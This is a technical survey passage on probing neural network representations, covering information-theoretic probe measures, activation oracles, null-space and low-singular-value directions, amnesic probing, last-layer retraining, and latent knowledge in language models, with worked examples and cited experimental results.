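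One way to check a probe's results is to apply a control function to the representation, such as one that keeps only the word's identity, and measure how much information is lost. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, show that changing the labels, as control tasks do, is equivalent to changing the representation if both changes are random. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences.

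Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. They adapt Hinton and van Camp's scheme, with the activations as the shared inputs, and count the bits needed to send the labels. The sender can transmit the probe's weights and the corrections with the bits-back code. The other method, called online coding, never sends the weights:

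1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels directly.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next, larger block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

If the activations make the property easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the total code is short. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The code lengths differed much more. With online coding, the real tags took 96,000 bits and the random ones 515,000. When the sender transmitted the weights, the totals were 85,000 and 470,000.

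ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, is an even clearer case. Accuracy there was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code. Code lengths also changed little between probes of different sizes, so researchers no longer need to tune the probe's size for a meaningful comparison, though they still have to choose a broad type of probe.

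Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, deals with information that a simpler baseline already provides. Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's score can mislead. For example, a layer that stored only the parts of speech that the word itself leaves uncertain would score worse than the word alone. Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline B and another on B together with z, and estimates

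I_V(z→y|B) = H_V(y|B) − H_V(y|B,z).

In the exclusive-or code, let B be the bit b and z be the bit a. Each scores 0 bits on its own, so subtracting one score from the other gives zero. But a nonlinear decoder that already has b gains the full 1 bit of information about colour from a.

ELMo's two contextual layers provided 0.20 and 0.16 bits about the part of speech beyond the input layer when measured by ordinary subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits when measured by conditional probing. About half of the apparent loss from the first contextual layer to the second was therefore information that the word alone supplied. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, part-of-speech information missing from the input layer also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction had indicated.

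*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still recommends control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, and checks that a result holds across random seeds and data splits. None of these controls shows whether the network uses what the probe finds.

### Usable information during training

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, used small nonlinear probes to re-examine whether training discards irrelevant information. They defined usable information as H(y) minus the probe's test loss, and proved that it cannot exceed the mutual information. Unlike binned estimates, this measure does not require choosing a bin size, but it depends on the choice of probe.

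In their main toy task, a network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of the left and right targets. It must choose the side whose target matches the checkerboard's dominant colour. The target colours swap sides at random, so the dominant colour and the correct side are independent. The network needs the dominant colour to work out the correct side, but can discard it afterwards.

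After training, the last layer of a small ReLU network had about 1 bit of usable information about the side and almost none about the colour. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained the network for 20 epochs to report the colour, some colour information remained in the last layer after 80 more epochs on the main task. Longer pretraining on colour also made the network less accurate on new examples.

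They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to predict only whether a picture's class number was even or odd. Usable information about this label rose towards 1 bit. Usable information about which of the ten classes the picture belonged to rose well above 1 bit, although training never used those labels, and then fell around epoch 100. By the end, the probe could extract no more information about the class than the even-or-odd label provides.

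The two-phase pattern, in which usable information rises and then falls during training, is not universal. In the ten-class task, the fall appeared only with batches of 128 or fewer pictures, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the information rose without falling later. On CIFAR-100, where the network had to sort pictures into 20 broad groups, the final representation was again nearly minimal, but usable information did not visibly rise and then fall.

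These results support part of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account, but for usable information. Saxe and colleagues found that binned information in tanh networks fell even without random batches, whereas the loss of usable information here depended on small batches and high learning rates. But the experiments track only a few chosen variables and use one size of probe. A stronger decoder might still recover the class of each picture from activations where only one bit can be extracted with the small probe.

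Pretraining had the opposite effect on CIFAR-100. Training on the 100 detailed labels for the first 20 epochs raised the final accuracy on the 20 groups from 83.5% to 85.6%, probably because a detailed label determines its group, while the dominant colour of a checkerboard gives no information by itself about the correct side.

### Epiplexity

V-information requires a target. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much a learner with limited computing time can extract from a dataset when nobody has chosen one. Let X be the dataset, and consider every program P that can calculate the probability of a possible dataset, and generate samples, within a time limit T. The best program P\* minimises

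|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of P\* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and the remaining average code length is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity counts the structure that the learner can find, and time-bounded entropy counts what still looks random to it.

A million fair coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every sequence the same probability. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, but a learner with limited time cannot distinguish the output from coin flips, so the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is negligible. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for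 learners limited to polynomial time.

Conditional epiplexity, defined for predicting labels y from inputs x, is the length of the best decoder, whereas V-information measures how much a decoder lowers the loss, regardless of the decoder's length. Suppose each of 10,000 words has one of 45 equally common tags. If a short rule gives the tag, the best decoder is short. If the tags are random, as in a control task, and the words occur often enough to be worth memorising, the best decoder needs a table of about 55,000 bits. For a family that includes both decoders, V-information is about 5.5 bits per word in both cases.

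Voita and Titov's code length adds a similar program length to the bits still needed to encode the data using the program's predictions, while epiplexity measures program length separately. Epiplexity is closer to the information in a network's weights than to the information in its activations, since it measures what a learner would have to store. High epiplexity does not mean that the stored structure is useful for any particular task.

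Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If encoding a token takes 8 bits early in training and 3 bits at the end, the early token contributes 5 bits to the estimate. This method uses a heuristic to separate structure from noise. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the KL divergences between the two networks. It usually gives lower values, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

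The theory guarantees much less structure than these estimates indicate. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, and they acknowledge that natural data seem to have far more.

### Decoders that answer in words

A probe can only test for a property that someone has already labelled. Some newer decoders, several of which Barez and colleagues review, instead use a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second prompt and lets the model continue the text. LatentQA trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers about them, and activation oracles extend this approach with more varied training data.

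These decoders can be right for the wrong reason. A decoder may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and then infer a plausible answer from that prompt. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and common. Even a true answer would not show that the original network had drawn the same inference.

Activation oracles can also miss information that is there. V-information measures what the best decoder in a family can extract, while an activation oracle is a single decoder with its own training history. In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva tested this in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, using copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They trained each copy to play a game in which it gives clues to a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked the oracles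 to name the secret word.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle that had seen the most activations from a copy with that word was the worst at naming it. These results are for copies trained only on the game. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies to refuse questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

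Linear probes could still detect the secret word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva also found that an oracle suppressed the word in its middle and later layers, where it turns the activations into an answer. This may be because the word was present in nearly all of that oracle's training activations. A constant signal does not help predict which answer is correct, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

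Probes trained on the copies' activations were nearly perfect, but they could have succeeded by identifying the copy rather than the word, because the training and test examples included activations from the same copies. The 94% success rate of the oracle trained on the original model is stronger evidence, because its training data included no activations from the copies.

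## Information in the activations that the output classifier does not use

A network's activations can contain decodable information that has little or no effect on its answer, such as the secret word that the activation oracles recovered. The output classifier may cancel the information exactly or give it so little weight that the answer barely changes. The information may be encoded nonlinearly, so that a linear map cannot use it. It may also be present in an early layer but lost in later ones.

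### Directions that cancel

Let z be the last layer's activations and W the output classifier's matrix, which has one row for each possible answer. Apart from constants, the logits are Wz, so each logit is the dot product of z with one row. If a vector v is orthogonal to every row, then Wv = 0, and adding v to z changes no logit. The vectors with this property form the null space of W, and the weighted sums of its rows form the row space. Every z splits in exactly one way into a part from each:

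z = z_row + z_null, and therefore Wz = W·z_row.

If no row is a weighted sum of the others, the row part is

z_row = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wz.

The right-hand side depends on z only through Wz. Someone who sees all the logits can therefore recover z_row exactly, but learns nothing about z_null beyond what z_row implies. A property can appear in both parts, so finding it in z_null does not prove that the classifier ignores it.

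For example, suppose a network has three activations and two answers, and the rows of W are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). The activations (4, 1, 2) are the sum of (3, 0, 3) and (1, 1, −1), and the logits are 6 and 3 with or without the second part. Suppose the network starts from (3, 0, 3) and stores the colour c of its input by adding 5c·(1, 1, −1).

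| Colour c | Activations | Logits | z₁ + z₂ − z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (8, 5, −2) | 6 and 3 | 15 |
| −1 | (−2, −5, 8) | 6 and 3 | −15 |

A probe that computes z₁ + z₂ − z₃ identifies the colour every time, although the network's answer and confidence stay the same when the colour changes. All three activations change with the colour, and each has a nonzero weight in at least one logit. Looking for activations with no outgoing weights would therefore miss the information that the classifier does not use.

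Moving the activations in a direction that raises every logit equally also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the example, moving z along (1, 1, 2) raises both logits by 3, and the probabilities depend only on z₁ − z₂. With k classes, at most k − 1 dimensions can affect the probabilities, so with ten classes and 512 activations, at least 503 dimensions have no effect.

Language models, by contrast, have far more possible tokens than final-layer activations. The output matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, called the unembedding, has 128,256 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns, one per activation. A matrix of this shape usually has no exact null space, which is consistent with the theorem that a model's output probabilities almost surely identify the prompt. But some directions in the activations may have very little effect on the output.

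### Directions with a faint effect

The singular value decomposition W = Σ σᵢaᵢvᵢᵀ ranks orthogonal directions vᵢ by their effect on the logits. A step of length 1 along vᵢ moves the logits by a distance equal to the singular value σᵢ, which is zero in the null space. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that a change δ in the final activations moves the logits by exactly Wδ. A large change along directions with small singular values can therefore have almost no effect on the output.

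In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream that the unembedding barely uses. The unembedding has 768 singular values, which drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. Some neurons in the last layer have unusually large output weights but write almost entirely into the directions with near-zero singular values. Stolfo and colleagues showed that these "entropy neurons" act through normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding.

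The three-activation example behaves similarly if the network divides z by its length before applying W. Without the colour component, the length is 4.2, the logits differ by 0.71, and the favoured answer has a probability of 0.67. Adding the colour component increases the length to 9.6 and lowers the probability to 0.58. The probability falls by the same amount for both colours, so the null-space component makes the network less confident without revealing which colour it encodes.

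To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues held a neuron at its average activation, first letting the normalisation scale adjust and then keeping it constant. The effect on the loss was about the same either way for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it was much smaller when the scale was constant.

However, a small change in the logits can still change the prediction a lot. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested the 5% of unembedding directions with the smallest singular values in ten language models. Xu replaced the final activations' component in these directions with its average over other documents, then compared this with random changes of the same length. The replacement changed the logits less than the random changes did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities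 several times as much.

Distance between logits counts every token equally, even though a prediction depends mostly on a few plausible tokens. For a small change, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.005 nats. The same changes to two very unlikely tokens move the logits just as far but give almost no divergence.

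Directions that are nearly null behave as the null-space account predicts. The two Qwen models in Xu's experiment have two or three singular values close to zero. Leaving those directions out roughly doubled the effect, from 3.5 and 4.1 times that of random changes to 7.7 and 8.5 times. Individual documents also varied a lot around the average. Across the ten models, the replacement changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47% to 68% of documents.

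### Nonlinear codes and earlier layers

In the exclusive-or code, the activations are a and b = a·c, and a linear decoder gains no usable information about the colour c. But if the logit is 2a + b, it is 3 or −3 when c = +1, and 1 or −1 when c = −1. You can still work out the colour from the logit's exact value, though not from its sign, which decides the answer.

It is hard to say how common such codes are in real networks. Belinkov notes that a few studies got higher accuracy with more complex probes, though the improvement may come from memorisation by the probe.

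Information in an early layer affects the answer only if the later layers pass it on or use it to compute something else. The checkerboard network of Kleinman and colleagues, for example, uses the dominant colour and then discards almost all usable information about it. Transformers are less likely to lose information this way, because skip connections carry it forward unless a layer overwrites it. In the three vision-language models that Fedzechkina and colleagues studied, probes were usually most accurate at an intermediate layer but about as accurate at the last one.

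### Yes-or-no questions about pictures

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple traced this information from the residual stream into the logits. They used 2,400 computer-generated scenes from CLEVR, each with three to ten objects that varied in shape, size, material and colour, and added copies distorted by noise or blur. They also used everyday photographs from MSCOCO, which have labels for 80 kinds of object. A typical question was whether the image contained a gray rubber cube.

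They put the questions to Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B, and trained linear probes on three kinds of data:

- the hidden states, meaning the residual stream at each layer;
- the "yes" and "no" logits that each layer implies, according to a tuned lens, a trained linear map from a layer's activations to a forecast of the final output;
- the final logits of the highest-scoring tokens, starting with only "yes" and "no".

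The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVR. The first four columns show balanced accuracy for attributes of the object in the question, which is the average of the accuracies for each possible value of the attribute. The last column shows the average error in estimating the number of other objects in the picture.

| What the probe sees | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Error in object count |
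|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "no" logits at every layer | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Top two final logits | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| As many final logits as layers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
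| Only the 20 highest logits per question | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

The two logits that decide the answer reveal almost nothing about the colour, but 30 to 40 logits reveal it about as well as the whole residual stream. The null-space split explains why. Two logits depend on only two rows of W, so they hide anything orthogonal to both rows. Each further logit adds a row and can expose one more direction, so whether information is inaccessible depends on how much of the output one sees.

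The other models followed the same pattern, though Llama-3.2-11B needed more logits. Its colour accuracy was 0.78 from hidden states, 0.14 from two logits, 0.60 from as many logits as the model has layers, and 0.75 from twice that number.

The colour result overstates how much unrequested information leaks, because many questions named the colour, as in "yellow sphere". Probes did better on attributes that the question mentioned, although they also beat chance on the others. The photographs give cleaner evidence. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen's hidden states predicted whether a person was in the picture with 0.94 accuracy. Probes on the top two logits scored 0.50, which is chance, and probes on 13 times as many logits as the model has layers scored 0.92.

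Fedzechkina and colleagues report that the noise level in a picture can be predicted from the top two logits, as one would expect, since noise often made the models switch from "yes" to "no". For Qwen on CLEVR, however, these two logits reduced the prediction error only from 1.00 to 0.78. Including the logits for every variant of "yes" and "no", such as different capitalisations, reduced it to 0.10.

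Many commercial services let users see the 20 highest logits for each answer. To simulate this, Fedzechkina and colleagues replaced all the remaining logits with the lowest visible one. Accuracy on colour dropped to 0.48, still about four times chance. In tests on two attributes, probes beat chance with as few as 100 training queries, and accuracy began to level off at around 5,000.

### Properties that the task does not need

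Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a property could not help with the task, then tested whether probes would still find it. The task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In one version of the data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish the three answers.

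They then probed the networks for tense, using new sentences in both tenses. For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, where chance was 50%. It was 82.9% when the network had trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% in both cases.

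An artificial task showed that pretrained vectors are not the only source of this unused information. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the letter c appeared at random in half of the strings. Probes detected the c with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower in networks with smaller representations, which solved the task just as well.

Ravichander and colleagues showed that tense was useless during training, but they did not show that it has no effect on the network's output. A network trained only on past-tense sentences could still respond differently to present-tense ones.

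### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by deleting a property from the activations and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. Their method applies the null-space split to the probe instead of the output classifier:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations onto the null space of the probe's matrix, which leaves that probe with nothing to read.
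3. Repeat with new probes until none does better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure its accuracy.

As a control, they also removed an equal number of random directions. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT. The model's input included the words it had to predict, and it predicted about 94% of them correctly before any directions were removed.

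| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after removing it | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect where phrases started from BERT's activations, but deleting that information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers had already used it. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, the same deletion lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, so the result also depends on the task.

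The main weakness of the method is that it also removes information unrelated to the property being tested. For grammatical roles, it removed as many as 738 directions from a representation with 768 dimensions, which leaves little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions harmed BERT's performance more than removing the property did, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

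They recommend two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of the other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE provably removes all linearly decodable information about the property. When grammatical roles were removed, BERT got 79.5% of words right with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, compared with about 94% after random removal. BERT therefore does use grammatical roles, but removing them lowers its accuracy by roughly 7 to 15 percentage points, rather than the 87 points in the original experiment.

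*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) suggests using the number of directions that must be removed as a rough measure of how strongly a property is present. But that number depends heavily on the removal method. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiments, removing grammatical roles took 779 projections with the original method and 41 with either alternative.

Linear erasure also fails to remove information that no linear probe can read. If every class has the same average activations, no linear probe can do better than guessing, by the convexity argument used for the exclusive-or code. In that code, the averages for the two colours are already equal, so linear erasure removes nothing. A later nonlinear layer could still use the colour, and the test would wrongly suggest that the network does not use it.

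Erasing a property can also remove others correlated with it. To check for this, both teams gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained the layer that predicts words. With the gentler methods, accuracy rose to about 97%, higher than before the erasure. Because the labels more than made up for the damage, the check may miss some losses.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Deleting a property can show that the network needs it. Swapping in activations from another input can also show what those activations contribute, because the network's answer should move towards the one it gives for that input. In one of Xu's tests, the most likely next word for the donor document, which supplied the activations, was the second most likely for the recipient. Swapping the component with the smallest singular values shifted the recipient's odds towards the donor's word in almost every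 model, and by more than random replacements of the same length.

Swapping parts of the activations in earlier layers shows that a network can depend on information that the unembedding barely reads. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) called the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". Some transformer components are well suited to writing into these directions, and others to reading from them. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models depend on information in the dark directions. They gave models random tokens followed by an exact repeat, which a model can normally continue by copying. Swapping the dark part of the activations between sequences lowered Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy by up to 95%, while a control swap in other directions left it largely intact.

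They also used passages that contradicted well-known facts. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. This fell to 22% after they shuffled the dark components between token positions in four middle layers, but only to 81% after the control. When questions about cities came without a passage, accuracy was 99% after the dark shuffle and 83% after the control. The dark directions therefore seem to help the model use its context more than they help it recall facts. The effect was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where preference for the passage fell from 83% to 65%.

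Swapping an activation can give a misleading result when the network stores the same information twice. Suppose the shape-and-colour network has two copies of the shape, z₁ = s and z₃ = s, and its logit is z₁ + 2z₃. For an input with s = +1, replacing z₁ with its value from the opposite shape lowers the logit from 3 to 1. The answer stays the same, so someone who checks only answers would wrongly conclude that the network ignores z₁.

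A swap can also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Kuleshova and colleagues found that strengthening the dark component made Llama-3.1-8B rely more on its context, but only up to a point, probably because larger changes produced unnatural states. They chose control directions that caused the same general damage to language modelling, while Xu matched the length of each change. Both controls help separate the effect of a particular direction from the harm that any disturbance would do.

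### Retraining only the last layer

Replacing the output classifier may be enough to recover useful information that it does not use. If w₂ were positive, changing the shape-and-colour network's output weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would make it output the colour.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this idea on image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the training pictures show water birds on water or land birds on land, so classifiers learn to rely on the background and do badly on the exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced its last layer with a new one, trained on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. For recognising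 blond hair in portraits, where blond men were rare, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points in both cases.

The original Waterbirds classifiers did use some information about the birds. A network trained with no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background got only 38.4% right on the worst combination of the two, but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. Its last layer could use information about the bird but gave the background too much weight.

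The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so the Waterbirds results alone do not show where the bird features came from. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy cue in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. When the two cues always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the easy one and got 0% right on the combination of cues where they did worst. A new linear classifier could still recover the harder cue with high accuracy if it was a digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse if it was a photograph of a car or truck, so the features are not always recoverable.

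Later work by Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training often produces features about as good as those from specialised methods. Qiu and colleagues removed the need for a balanced set by giving more weight to held-out examples that the network gets wrong. But retraining the last layer has limits. On pictures where shape and texture conflict, it raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on images without natural textures raised it to 81.4%.

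In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retraining the last layer can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group on medical data but remains susceptible to misleading cues. A new linear layer can only reweight the directions the network already provides. If one direction mixes the relevant feature with the misleading one, and no other direction separates them, the earlier layers have to change too.

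## Facts a language model stores but does not state

Suppose a language model's training text states that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but the model names another band when asked who played their first gig there. The same wrong answer could have any of three causes. Training may have left no trace of the fact in the weights. The weights may store the fact, but the question may fail to bring it into the activations, so that no layer represents Oasis as the answer. Or the weights may store the fact and the activations may represent Oasis as the answer, but the output classifier gives another name a higher score.

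### Memorised biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how information stored in weights reaches activations. They invented 100,000 people, so that the facts about them could not appear in any other training data, and generated a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small transformers on the biographies until the models predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

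With one biography per person, the models answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. They did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Much of the improvement came from varying the sentence order. Without any rewording, accuracy was 4.4% with one random order per person and 70% with five.

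Allen-Zhu and Li then used nearly linear probes to find when each fact appeared in the activations. In models trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer did no better than guessing until the token just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. These models had linked the employer to all the preceding text ("born on this date, from this city, studied at this university"), so the person's name alone did not retrieve it. In models trained on varied biographies, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

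Varied training text therefore made more information about the employer usable by simple decoders when the model had read only the name. The mutual information between the activations and the employer was the same in all of these models, because the activations almost surely identify the name.

Two changes to training improved answers about people whose own biographies were not rewritten. Models trained from the start on a mix of one biography per person and questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Varying the biographies of some people also improved answers about the rest. The people are fictional and the models small, but the results suggest that real models will struggle most with facts that their training text states rarely and always in the same way.

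### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In their main experiment, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of a certain film. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. When a prompt gave the description of someone whose name had always come first, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

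Next-token training may explain this, because it rewards weights that produce the film after the director's name but never the name after the film. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%, which is evidence that the training objective matters.

More data does not remove the reversal curse, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained only forwards with the same amount of computing.

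### Probes for truth

Other researchers have looked for facts that reach the activations but not the answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones without telling it which were true:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No".
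2. Run the model on both and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from the first and the average "No" activations from the second, which removes the difference between the two words.
4. Train a linear probe to give the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of one half. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

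Averaged over five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own outputs were correct 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after Burns and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that each answer came up half the time. This adjustment alone closed about half of the gap. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

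*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the objection that the direction this method finds may not represent knowledge. Any prominent feature that one statement in each pair has and the other lacks can make the loss just as small.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used labelled examples instead and showed that a probe's performance depends on which token it reads. In a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, for example, the signal is strongest at "Hartford". They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On trivia questions, a probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best output-based score they compared it with reached 0.75. They also found cases where a probe favoured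 the correct answer although the model usually generated a wrong one. However, a probe trained on one task did not generalize to tasks that needed different skills.

A probe of this kind may only detect that a question is easy. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations on a question to predict whether a second model would answer it correctly. In most cases this worked about as well as using the second model's own activations, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On questions that only one model answered correctly, a model's own activations predicted its correctness about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

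False answers can come from the same internal process as true ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) altered activations at different layers and found that errors based on strong associations follow nearly the same path as correct recall. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true.

### Inside-Out

Comparing different answers to the same question avoids the problem of easy questions. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built their definition of knowledge on such comparisons. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and let a scoring method S give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to S, is

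K = share of correct–wrong pairs in which S gives the correct answer the higher score.

The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, though the experiment used only one. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score computed from its internal states gives a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They chose these relations because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. For each question they took the model's top answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the true answer if it was missing. They used a language model to label which candidates were correct.

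The comparison used four scores. Two measured how likely the model was to generate a candidate answer, with and without a correction for length. A third, P(True), was the probability the model gave to the word "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it processed the question and the answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder than it looks, because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

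| Candidate | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe had the highest average K for every model and relation. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output-based score, so the models were better at checking answers than at generating them.

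For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. Counting only the cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1% lowers this to 7.2%.

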